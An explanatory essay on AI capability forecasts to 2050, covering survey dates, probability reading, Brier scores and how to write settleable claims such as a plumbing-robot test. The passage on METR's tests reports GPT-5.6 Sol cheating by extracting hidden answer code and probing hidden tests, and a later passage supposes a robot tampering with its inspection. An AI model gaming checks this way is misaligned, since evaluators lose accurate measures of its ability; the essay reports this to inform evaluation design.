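# AI capability deadlines to 2050: how to define them, and how far to trust the forecasts when experts disagree

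## What a capability deadline is, and what experts now say about 2050

A capability deadline is a claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will, or will not, be able to do a stated task by a stated date, such as "AI will be able to run a primary school by 2050". Governments, investors and research laboratories plan around such claims, although experts give dates decades apart.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. AGI here means AI that outperforms skilled professionals at desk work. Researchers surveyed for AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated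 by 2098, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows development.

Part of this spread is not disagreement at all, because the dates belong to different achievements.

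| Achievement | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AGI, as the expert panel defines it | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour; most panel members agree that it exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
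| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Even odds by 2042 |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Even odds by 2098 |

One person could expect the automated AI researcher in 2027 and the full automation of labour in 2098 without contradiction. Other pairs of dates are hard to reconcile. AI Impacts has used the HLMI definition since its first survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes. The definition covers every task, including manual work. Machines that met it would already outdo professionals at desk work, yet the survey's date for HLMI is eight years earlier than the panel's date for AGI.

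Definitions can't explain the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project either. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The panel's median expert gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century, and the panel's definition requires a lower level of skill. That definition also requires a price limit, commercial availability and the agreement of the panel's members, but these are unlikely to account for a gap of more than a decade. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the human researchers checked. They argue that differing definitions produce much of the apparent disagreement, but that people with similar training,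 in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

The AI Futures Project relied above all on a report about the pace of research inside the AI company Anthropic, written by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the commentator Zvi, discusses the same report and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Few people can check who is right, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

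The dates also depend on conditions that newspapers tend to omit. The panel's 2050 assumes arrival before 2100. The AI Futures Project's 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. AI Impacts' dates assume that science continues without disruption, at least in the wording of the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. If governments stopped the training of advanced systems next year, the 2027 forecast would no longer apply, but that wouldn't make it wrong.

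### Ability, use and replacement

A capability deadline concerns only what AI is able to do, such as translating a commercial contract as accurately as a professional translator. Whether law firms use AI to translate their contracts, and whether they have stopped paying people to do it, are separate questions. Headlines combine all three claims as "AI will do translation", but each can be true while the others are false.

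Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists usually forecast when it will affect the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

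How long the gaps last is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But that figure measures use, and people can use a chatbot daily without it replacing anyone. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, separately forecasts the length of this "diffusion gap", which it defines as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. The essay gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten.

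A firm may also adopt AI before it can match the firm's staff, because it is cheaper, or dismiss staff and credit AI with work that no AI is doing. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that many economists regard companies' talk of AI-driven layoffs as cover for mismanagement. Layoffs and full employment are therefore both poor evidence of whether AI has met a capability deadline.

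### Positive and negative deadlines

A positive deadline has the form "AI will be able to do this by 2050". The negative form, "AI will not be able to do this by 2050", is an incapability claim. For the same task and date, the probabilities of the two claims must add up to 100%, so anyone who gives 70% to the positive claim must give 30% to the negative one.

However, one successful demonstration is enough to prove a positive deadline right, possibly decades early, and to refute the corresponding incapability claim. A single failure cannot refute the deadline or prove the incapability claim, because the testers may have lacked the right tools or the money to try for longer, and next year's system may succeed. An incapability claim for 2050 can therefore be proved wrong at any time until then, but it can be proved right only at the end of the period.

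Few researchers now seem eager to take that side. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes an academic as saying it is "now very hard to find concrete tasks" that AI researchers would confidently say are out of AI's reach "anytime soon". This is one person's impression of colleagues, and ruling a task out "anytime soon" is a much weaker claim than ruling it out by 2050. Numerical forecasts leave more room for doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

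A claim that AI can *never* do something has no deadline, so nobody can confirm it by waiting. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 3.9% answered that AGI is impossible and 22.3% that it already exists. The sample is small, but the second figure suggests that a forecast using a definition like this one would be hard to settle. The researchers were judging the same existing AI systems, yet they disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. They had to decide for themselves how wide a "wide range" is and how good a well-trained person is.

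### How to read a forecast

A forecast is more informative when it gives the probability that an event will have happened by the end of each year, rather than a single year. These probabilities can only rise or stay level over time. Astral Codex Ten's forecast for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The median year is the year when the probability reaches 50%, here 2034. This means that such AI is as likely to arrive before 2034 as after it or never, not that it will arrive in 2034. Half of the probability in this forecast lies outside the eighteen years from 2027 to 2045.

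For this reason AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points on the distribution instead of the median. It summarises the surveyed researchers' forecasts as a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group, so a panel's "median expert" is the answer with half of the others above it and half below. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline date of 2050 uses both senses and is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so it can mislead. The median expert gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers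 to two questions need not come from the same person. The panel therefore considers AGI by 2050 somewhat less likely than not, and its unconditional median year falls between 2050 and 2065.

Whether to believe such numbers depends partly on the forecaster's record. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 30% of the events given a 30% chance occur. Calibration alone has limited value. Someone who gives each of a hundred events a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated if thirty of them happen, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict which thirty.

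The Brier score also captures this. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that then happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If the event does not happen, the score is 0.01. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 on every question, whatever the outcome.

The error is squared so that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by stating the event's true probability. If that probability is *q*, the expected score from stating *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster cannot affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Overconfidence and underconfidence therefore both raise the expected score.

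A single score is still weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Events with a true chance of 10% happen one time in ten, and an excellent forecaster who gave that 10% will then score 0.81. It takes a long run of settled forecasts to tell skill from luck, and Sarma and colleagues complain that AGI forecasting lacks one. The forecasting platform Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions, has a good calibration record, but mostly on short-term questions with precise wording. Nobody has a record on AGI, and the forecasts for 2050 can't be scored until then unless the predicted event happens sooner.

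### Who counts as an expert

"Experts" in this field covers at least four kinds of people. AI Impacts surveys one kind, machine-learning researchers, whom it finds through their publications at leading academic venues. They know the methods first-hand, but that doesn't make them practised forecasters. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

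Staff at AI laboratories can see systems and internal measurements before anyone else, but they also have money and reputations at stake in what the public believes about AI. Sarma and colleagues observe that some laboratory leaders place AGI between one and four years away.

Superforecasters are generalists selected for their high accuracy in earlier rounds of forecasting tournaments. Combined forecasts from skilled generalists can match or beat those of specialists on well-specified questions. It is much less clear whether this skill extends to unprecedented events several decades away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047, three years from the experts' median.

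Economists know how technologies spread and affect output and wages, and their forecasts mostly concern use and replacement. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Even assuming rapid AI progress, hardly anyone outside the AI industry expected economic growth above 4% a year. Because this forecast is about the economy, it is compatible with AI gaining the abilities themselves very early.

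The boundaries between the groups are loose. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, while the AI Futures Project, whose members build mathematical models of AI progress, belongs to none of the four groups. It still matters which group a forecast comes from, because the groups make different errors. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and judged that superforecasters and AI researchers had mostly expected too little progress, while company leaders had expected slightly too much.

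A capability deadline for 2050 therefore raises two questions. The first is what its author must specify about the task, the system, the test and the date so that people who disagree now will have to agree on the result. The second is what a reader can infer about how wrong any one forecaster is likely to be when informed people still differ by decades over a clearly defined claim.

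## What a claim that AI will be unable to do something by a given year must specify

Suppose someone claims that "No machine will be able to do a plumber's job by 2050", and in 2050 a robot can replace a tap in a modern house at ten times a plumber's price, but it can't reach the pipes under an old floor and it floods one kitchen in twenty. People will disagree about whether the claim was right. Learning more about the robot won't settle the disagreement, because it is about what "do", "a plumber's job" and "by 2050" meant. The outcomes of some bets on AI have depended on wording of this kind, and wording also affects the dates that researchers give in surveys.

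Decision analysis, the study of how to structure choices under uncertainty, has a test for such claims. Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, calls it the clarity test; others call it the clairvoyance test. A claim passes if a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and measuring device could say whether it came true without asking what its author meant. In his later teaching, Howard described a clairvoyant who knew all events and measurable quantities, past and future, but had no judgement.

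The clairvoyant can't make judgements, which rules out a lot of ordinary language, such as a "competent" repair or a "reasonable" price. An author who wants to keep such words has to specify who will judge whether they apply. "At least four of five licensed inspectors will pass the repair" is clear enough, since the clairvoyant can look up the inspectors' votes.

"Able" is harder to define. The clairvoyant knows everything that happens, but an ability concerns what would happen if somebody tried. If nobody ever gives a robot a leaking pipe to fix, the clairvoyant has no event from which to tell whether it could have fixed one. A claim that AI will be unable to do something must therefore specify an event that would refute it, and what the verdict is if nobody tries to bring that event about.

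### The task, the pass mark and the human comparison

A job title covers many tasks, so a claim about a job must specify how to choose the ones that the machine will attempt. Plumbers, for example, install boilers, trace leaks, order parts and explain the bill. A developer would choose an easy demonstration, such as fitting a new tap on a clean wall, rather than the work in a Victorian basement that a sceptic would choose. The fairest rule is usually to draw tasks at random from a population that the claim describes, such as all the domestic call-outs that plumbing firms in one city receive in a year.

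The choice of test instances can determine whether a claim is true, even when the task looks the same. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models on puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, but scored 13.3% with the official test software on the games that anyone can play online. A claim that the model would stay below 10% would therefore be true or false depending on which set of games it covered.

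A test can also contain too few relevant tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled people. The technology news site The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people sixteen hours or more. The suite therefore can't settle a claim about month-long projects.

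The claim must also specify a success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, points out that charts of time horizons generally use 50% or 80%. A 50% success rate may be enough for a machine that looks for mathematical proofs, but it is useless for one that joins gas pipes. The claim must also say how many attempts are allowed, which matters just as much. A system that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in a hundred. If a proof checker can identify the correct proof with very little computation, that system can in practice prove the theorem. A robot plumber with the same success rate would leave about 95 failed repairs out of a hundred.

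The claim must also specify which humans the AI is compared with, whether novices, typical professionals or the best in the world. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested about 500 members of the public. It explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, which excludes people who gave up. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the benchmark's scale, which rewards finishing in few moves.

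"AI will not match people at ARC-AGI-3" could therefore mean that AI will stay below the average tester's score of 48% or that it will stay below full marks. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that ARC Prize tested in September 2026, scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, which is above the testers' average but well below full marks. The comparison with the testers is rough because the two scores may come from different sets of games.

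### Cost, help and the software around the model

Without a cost limit, a single repair by a machine that costs a million dollars a visit would refute the plumber claim. Even "as cheaply as a person" is ambiguous, because the human cost depends on what one counts. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 for each game attempted, plus a bonus for each game completed. The foundation also calculated that the energy a player's brain uses during a game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, about 19,000 times less. A sensible claim would use the wage, because that is what an employer saves.

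Cost can make it unclear whether a prediction has come true, even for an everyday task. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and in August it graded them. One was that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests, from the invitations to the piñata. The grade was "unclear". Perhaps AI could already do it, but only with more setup and computing than anyone would want to pay for.

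A time limit has the same effect. She also predicted that AI would play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after several months of play. A month later Claude Fable, also from Anthropic, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about fifty hours, which she judged not far from a child's time. Without a time limit, the first result might have been enough to fulfil the prediction.

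The largest recent reversal came from changing the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it selected, and its best score was 62.7%, in a run that cost $26,098. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories so that the model could reuse earlier work. Astra's best score there was 99.9%, in a run that cost $18,817. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%.

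So "no AI will reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026" was false in one harness and, going by Astra's results, true in the other. ARC Prize publishes both results because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its own developer built for it. The second kind of result is usually the relevant one for a claim that AI will be unable to do something, because a model that succeeds once an available memory feature is switched on is able to do the task.

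People lose track of such conditions quickly. OpenAI cited a score of 99.9% when it announced that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling. Many outlets then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, according to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW. TNW had printed the same comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

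A claim must also specify which tools are allowed. In a third harness, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote maze solvers and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools. A claim about plumbing should allow tools for both the AI and the human plumbers it is compared with, because plumbers need tools to do their work.

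Human help is harder to detect than tool use. One Planned Obsolescence prediction required AI to make a sellable visual novel, a simple choose-your-own-adventure game, from a one-paragraph description. Several games on sale are advertised as made almost entirely by AI, but the author suspects that most involved more human revision than her wording allowed. Testing such a claim requires a record of who did what, because the finished game doesn't show how much people revised it.

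The rules must also cover success by a forbidden route. METR (2026) ran into this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and elsewhere it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR therefore calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

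| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least sixteen hours, so Sol ranks either behind it or far ahead of it, depending on the figure used. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR believes Sol is not far beyond the best existing models, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to accept. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so the claim should also specify the instructions given to the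 model.

### Which systems count, what proves it, and when

A claim may cover systems sold to the public, systems a company uses internally, or any system anywhere. This choice already affects measurements of AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR, with access to the company's data, put the figure at 1.9. The news site Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could still have maintained that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

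The claim must specify which AI systems count. Counting any system comes closest to what people mean by "AI will be unable", but outsiders can't search every laboratory. Counting only systems on public sale makes the claim easy to check, but these can lag behind what laboratories have. Access can also change after a release. The Decoder reported in the summer of 2026 that the US government was blocking access to Anthropic's recently released Mythos 5. A workable compromise is to count any system, released or not, that passes a test in front of outsiders.

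The outsiders need to be independent too. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a forecasting company, recommends naming the document or announcement that would prove the event happened. But even a well-known benchmark can be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests the model cannot see. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a limit of the models.

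OpenAI then audited the 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were so narrow that they rejected many correct solutions. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

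The roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a forecast that "no AI will reach 90%" could have come true for a reason unrelated to programming ability.

The same benchmark could also overstate a model's ability. Its problems and solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning showed that it had memorized the name of a required parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but the aggregator NeuronFeed reports that the company later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI has a stake in these findings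 because its own models compete on the benchmarks, but anyone can check an example like `get_annotation`.

A named source may also stop publishing. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert check 100 forecasting questions that their software had written. The expert annulled three because the data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the named sources did not publish the required figures for the other two. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8%. The questions from Bosse and colleagues ran for about three months, but a claim about 2050 needs its source to last for a quarter of a century, so it should name a backup source.

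The claim should give a calendar date, because "by 2050" can mean before 1 January 2050 or before 1 January 2051. It should also specify which event must happen before that date, since a robot might do the work in December, the inspectors might report in March, and a journal might publish the result a year later.

Finally, the claim must specify how to judge it if nobody runs the test. The blog's author, for example, asked two AI models to help grade the birthday party prediction. Claude Fable thought an AI had probably already organised such a party without anyone documenting it, while GPT-5.6 Sol thought the prediction had probably not yet come true. If an untested claim counts as correct, the sceptic can win because the test was too dull or too expensive to run. But if it counts as void, the sceptic may never win, because developers seldom submit machines that are certain to fail the test.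 The best protection is to set aside money in advance for a test near the deadline.

### What successes and failures prove

A single success refutes a claim that AI will be unable to do something, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation, meaning that testers didn't use the prompts, tools, time and money needed to get the system to show its best. Early failures can prove little, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Within the same year, Astra passed 60%, even in the harness that was less favourable to it.

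Better models account for much of that rise, but the test setup caused part of the earlier failure. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model had to work out each game afresh every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

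ARC Prize had also expected that even if an AI solved the games, it would still need many more moves than people. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its maximum reasoning effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

A run of failures can put an upper limit on a system's success rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. Suppose that a system succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. So 30 attempts without a success show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 10%. A system with a true success rate of 2% still has a 55% chance of failing all 30. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes 299 failures in a row.

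These bounds apply only to the system and harness tested, and to the kind of task sampled. Thirty attempts at the same blocked drain provide little evidence about other drains, and failures by a 2026 robot, however many, don't put a statistical limit on what a 2040 robot can do.

Once a claim includes a pass mark, a single success is no more conclusive than a single failure. A video of a robot fixing a tap refutes "no machine will ever fix a tap" but not "no machine will fix taps at least nine times in ten". Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate is above 90% takes 29 successes in a row. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of 28 in a row would be 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, and the chance of 29 would be 4.7%. With one failure, it takes 46 attempts.

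Repeated testing can also let a weak machine pass by luck. Suppose a hundred different robots take the 29-job test over the years, each with a true success rate of 85% per job. Each has a 0.9% chance of a perfect run, but the chance that at least one of the hundred does it is 59%. Requiring a second test on fresh jobs fixes this with little extra work, since the chance that any of the hundred passes both is under 1%.

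A claim must also specify whether it means "never before 2050" or "still unable in 2050". Astronauts walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, yet no country could have sent anyone there in 2000. An AI capability can be lost in the same way when a company withdraws a model or stops making a robot. One success in 2035 would refute the claim that no machine will do a job before 2050. Refuting the claim that machines will be unable to do it in 2050 requires a working machine in that year, or a good reason to think that one could be rebuilt. Most people who claim that AI will be unable to do something by a given year seem to mean "never before" that year, and they should write it that way because it is much easier to check.

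### Benchmarks, panels, prizes and customers

There are four common ways to settle a claim, and each can go wrong in both directions.

| Method | What settles the claim | How it can miss a real ability | How it can credit an ability that isn't there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A score above a fixed threshold | Faulty tests; an unsuitable harness | Memorised answers; forbidden shortcuts |
| Expert panel | Named judges vote on finished work | Judges raise their standards, or mark down work that they know a machine did | Judges see only a few polished examples |
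| Prize contest | The organiser awards the prize under published rules | Limits on computing power; strong developers stay away | Entrants tune a system to the contest's tasks |
| Market use | Customers pay for the work | Law, liability or price keeps a capable machine off the market | Hidden human help; buyers accept worse work because it is cheap |

Benchmarks are easy to repeat and can be used to test any number of systems. However, Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. A threshold on a 2026 benchmark is therefore a poor basis for a claim about 2050. METR's own tests have a similar problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research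 are getting harder to measure.

A panel can judge work that no automatic test can score, such as the design of a new AI evaluation, which has no answer key. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design such evaluations for its November 2026 update, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. That verdict depends on what METR's staff find useful, and a panel in 2050 will have different members with different expectations. A claim that relies on a panel should specify how its members will be chosen and require that they also judge some human work for comparison, without knowing who did which work.

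A prize pays people to look for a success, so an unclaimed prize is better evidence of inability than a lack of reported successes, though how much better depends on the rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that entries to the foundation's contests on the competition site Kaggle run under strict computing limits. If nobody wins such a contest, small and efficient systems have failed, but the largest commercial models may never have entered.

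Market use tests a machine on real jobs, with customers who complain, and it provides some evidence when there has been no formal test. Planned Obsolescence confidently concluded that no AI had yet organised a hundred-guest wedding from start to finish, because plenty of people would pay for the service and others would have heard about it. That inference is reasonable where demand is strong and nothing prevents adoption. It is much weaker for plumbing, where a city might license only human plumbers or insurers might refuse to cover a robot.

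Data from real use can also contradict benchmarks. Naam argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart imply, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, a claim that AI will be unable to do something could be proved false on a benchmark years before it is proved false in real use. But his figures describe what AI did within particular companies, and poor integration or cautious managers could lower them even if the AI were able to do more.

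### A plumber's job by 2050, in three versions

The plumber claim can now take a form that people could settle. The shortest repair is to choose one task and one date:

> **Version 1.** Before 1 January 2051, no machine will replace a leaking kitchen tap in an occupied home without human help.

This closes the loophole in "a plumber's job", which let either side decide afterwards which work counted. It costs almost nothing to check. But one success is enough to refute it, so a developer could rehearse with a single model of tap, fail ninety-nine times and film the hundredth attempt. The next version replaces the chosen task with a sample of real work:

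> **Version 2.** Before 1 January 2051, no machine will pass the following test. An organiser picks 100 jobs at random from the domestic call-outs that plumbing firms in Leeds, Lyon and Osaka receive in one month. The machine may use any tools but gets no human help beyond being let into the building. Each job may take at most twice the local median time for such work and cost at most twice the local median price. Licensed inspectors, who do not know whether a person or a machine did the job, must pass at least 96 of the 100.

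Under Version 2, a lucky or hand-picked success is no longer enough to pass. The pass mark of 96 out of 100 comes from the same arithmetic as before. A machine with a true success rate of 90% would reach it only 2.4% of the time. Requiring 29 successes in a row would make the test shorter, but it would fail more good machines. A machine that succeeds 97% of the time has a 41% chance of completing 29 jobs without a failure and an 82% chance of completing at least 96 out of 100.

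The test now costs real money, and the sample is no longer quite random, because some households will refuse to let an experimental robot near their pipes. Nor does Version 2 ensure that anyone will hold the test, or deal with a robot that switches off a leak detector instead of mending the leak. A third version adds those rules:

> **Version 3.** The claim fails if any machine, on sale or not, passes the Version 2 test twice, on separate sets of 100 jobs, and the organiser publishes the inspectors' reports before 1 January 2051. A job counts as a failure if the machine tampered with the inspection. If nobody has held the test since 1 January 2048, the two sides pay for one in 2050 and invite every developer of repair robots to enter. If no developer enters, the claim stands, or is void if the law forbids the test. If licensed inspectors no longer exist, the national engineering academies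 of the three countries appoint replacements.

Under Version 2, a sceptic could win simply because nobody had checked whether robots could do the work. Version 3 closes this loophole by letting the sceptic win only after an open invitation. The rule about the law prevents a ban on robots from counting as proof that they cannot do the work.

A clairvoyant could settle Version 3 with very few questions, but it may no longer be the claim people cared about. A teenager choosing a trade wants to know whether there will be work for plumbers, which also depends on wages, licensing and customers' preferences. A robotics researcher may want to know whether machines can cope with unfamiliar and awkward places, and Version 3 may not settle that either. By 2050 builders may have installed snap-together pipes throughout the three cities, so that a fairly clumsy robot passes, or a machine may handle every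 house in Leeds but be useless in a hospital.

A precise claim about what AI will be unable to do will also often be proved false earlier than the broad claim it replaced. Planned Obsolescence chose its tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and notes that this also made them disproportionately easy for AI. Naam similarly complains that mechanically scored benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. When a precise claim is proved false, the broad claim becomes less likely but may still hold.

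A worse problem with vague claims is that nobody can learn from them. A forecaster who says only that "machines won't replace plumbers" will never have a track record. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) observe in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that research on forecasting accuracy in effect deals only with events defined well enough to settle.

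By giving a probability for each version, a forecaster can recover some of what is lost when a claim is made precise. The probabilities should rise from Version 1 to Version 3, because a machine must do more to disprove each successive version. Someone might give Version 1 a 10% chance of holding until the deadline, Version 2 a 55% chance and Version 3 a 65% chance. The 45-point jump from Version 1 to Version 2 would mean that this person expects robots to have the dexterity for plumbing well before 2050, but doubts that they will be reliable and cheap enough to do it for a living.

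## Bets and public forecasting questions with written terms

To make a bet, two people who disagree about AI must accept the same wording before either knows the result. Long Bets exists for this purpose and keeps wagers and their terms on public record, for decades if necessary. When it launched, Wired reported that its founders hoped money and accountability would improve collective foresight. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus apply the same idea to written questions that anyone can answer. Five cases, the oldest from 1968, show how such terms work in practice and how much a result can depend on details that seemed minor at the time.

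### David Levy and the chess programs

In August 1968 David Levy, then chess champion of Scotland, beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor of AI, in a friendly game at a conference party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, recall that Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and that McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half of the bet. Levy was earning £895 a year, according to *The History of Computer Chess*, so he was risking more than half a year's income.

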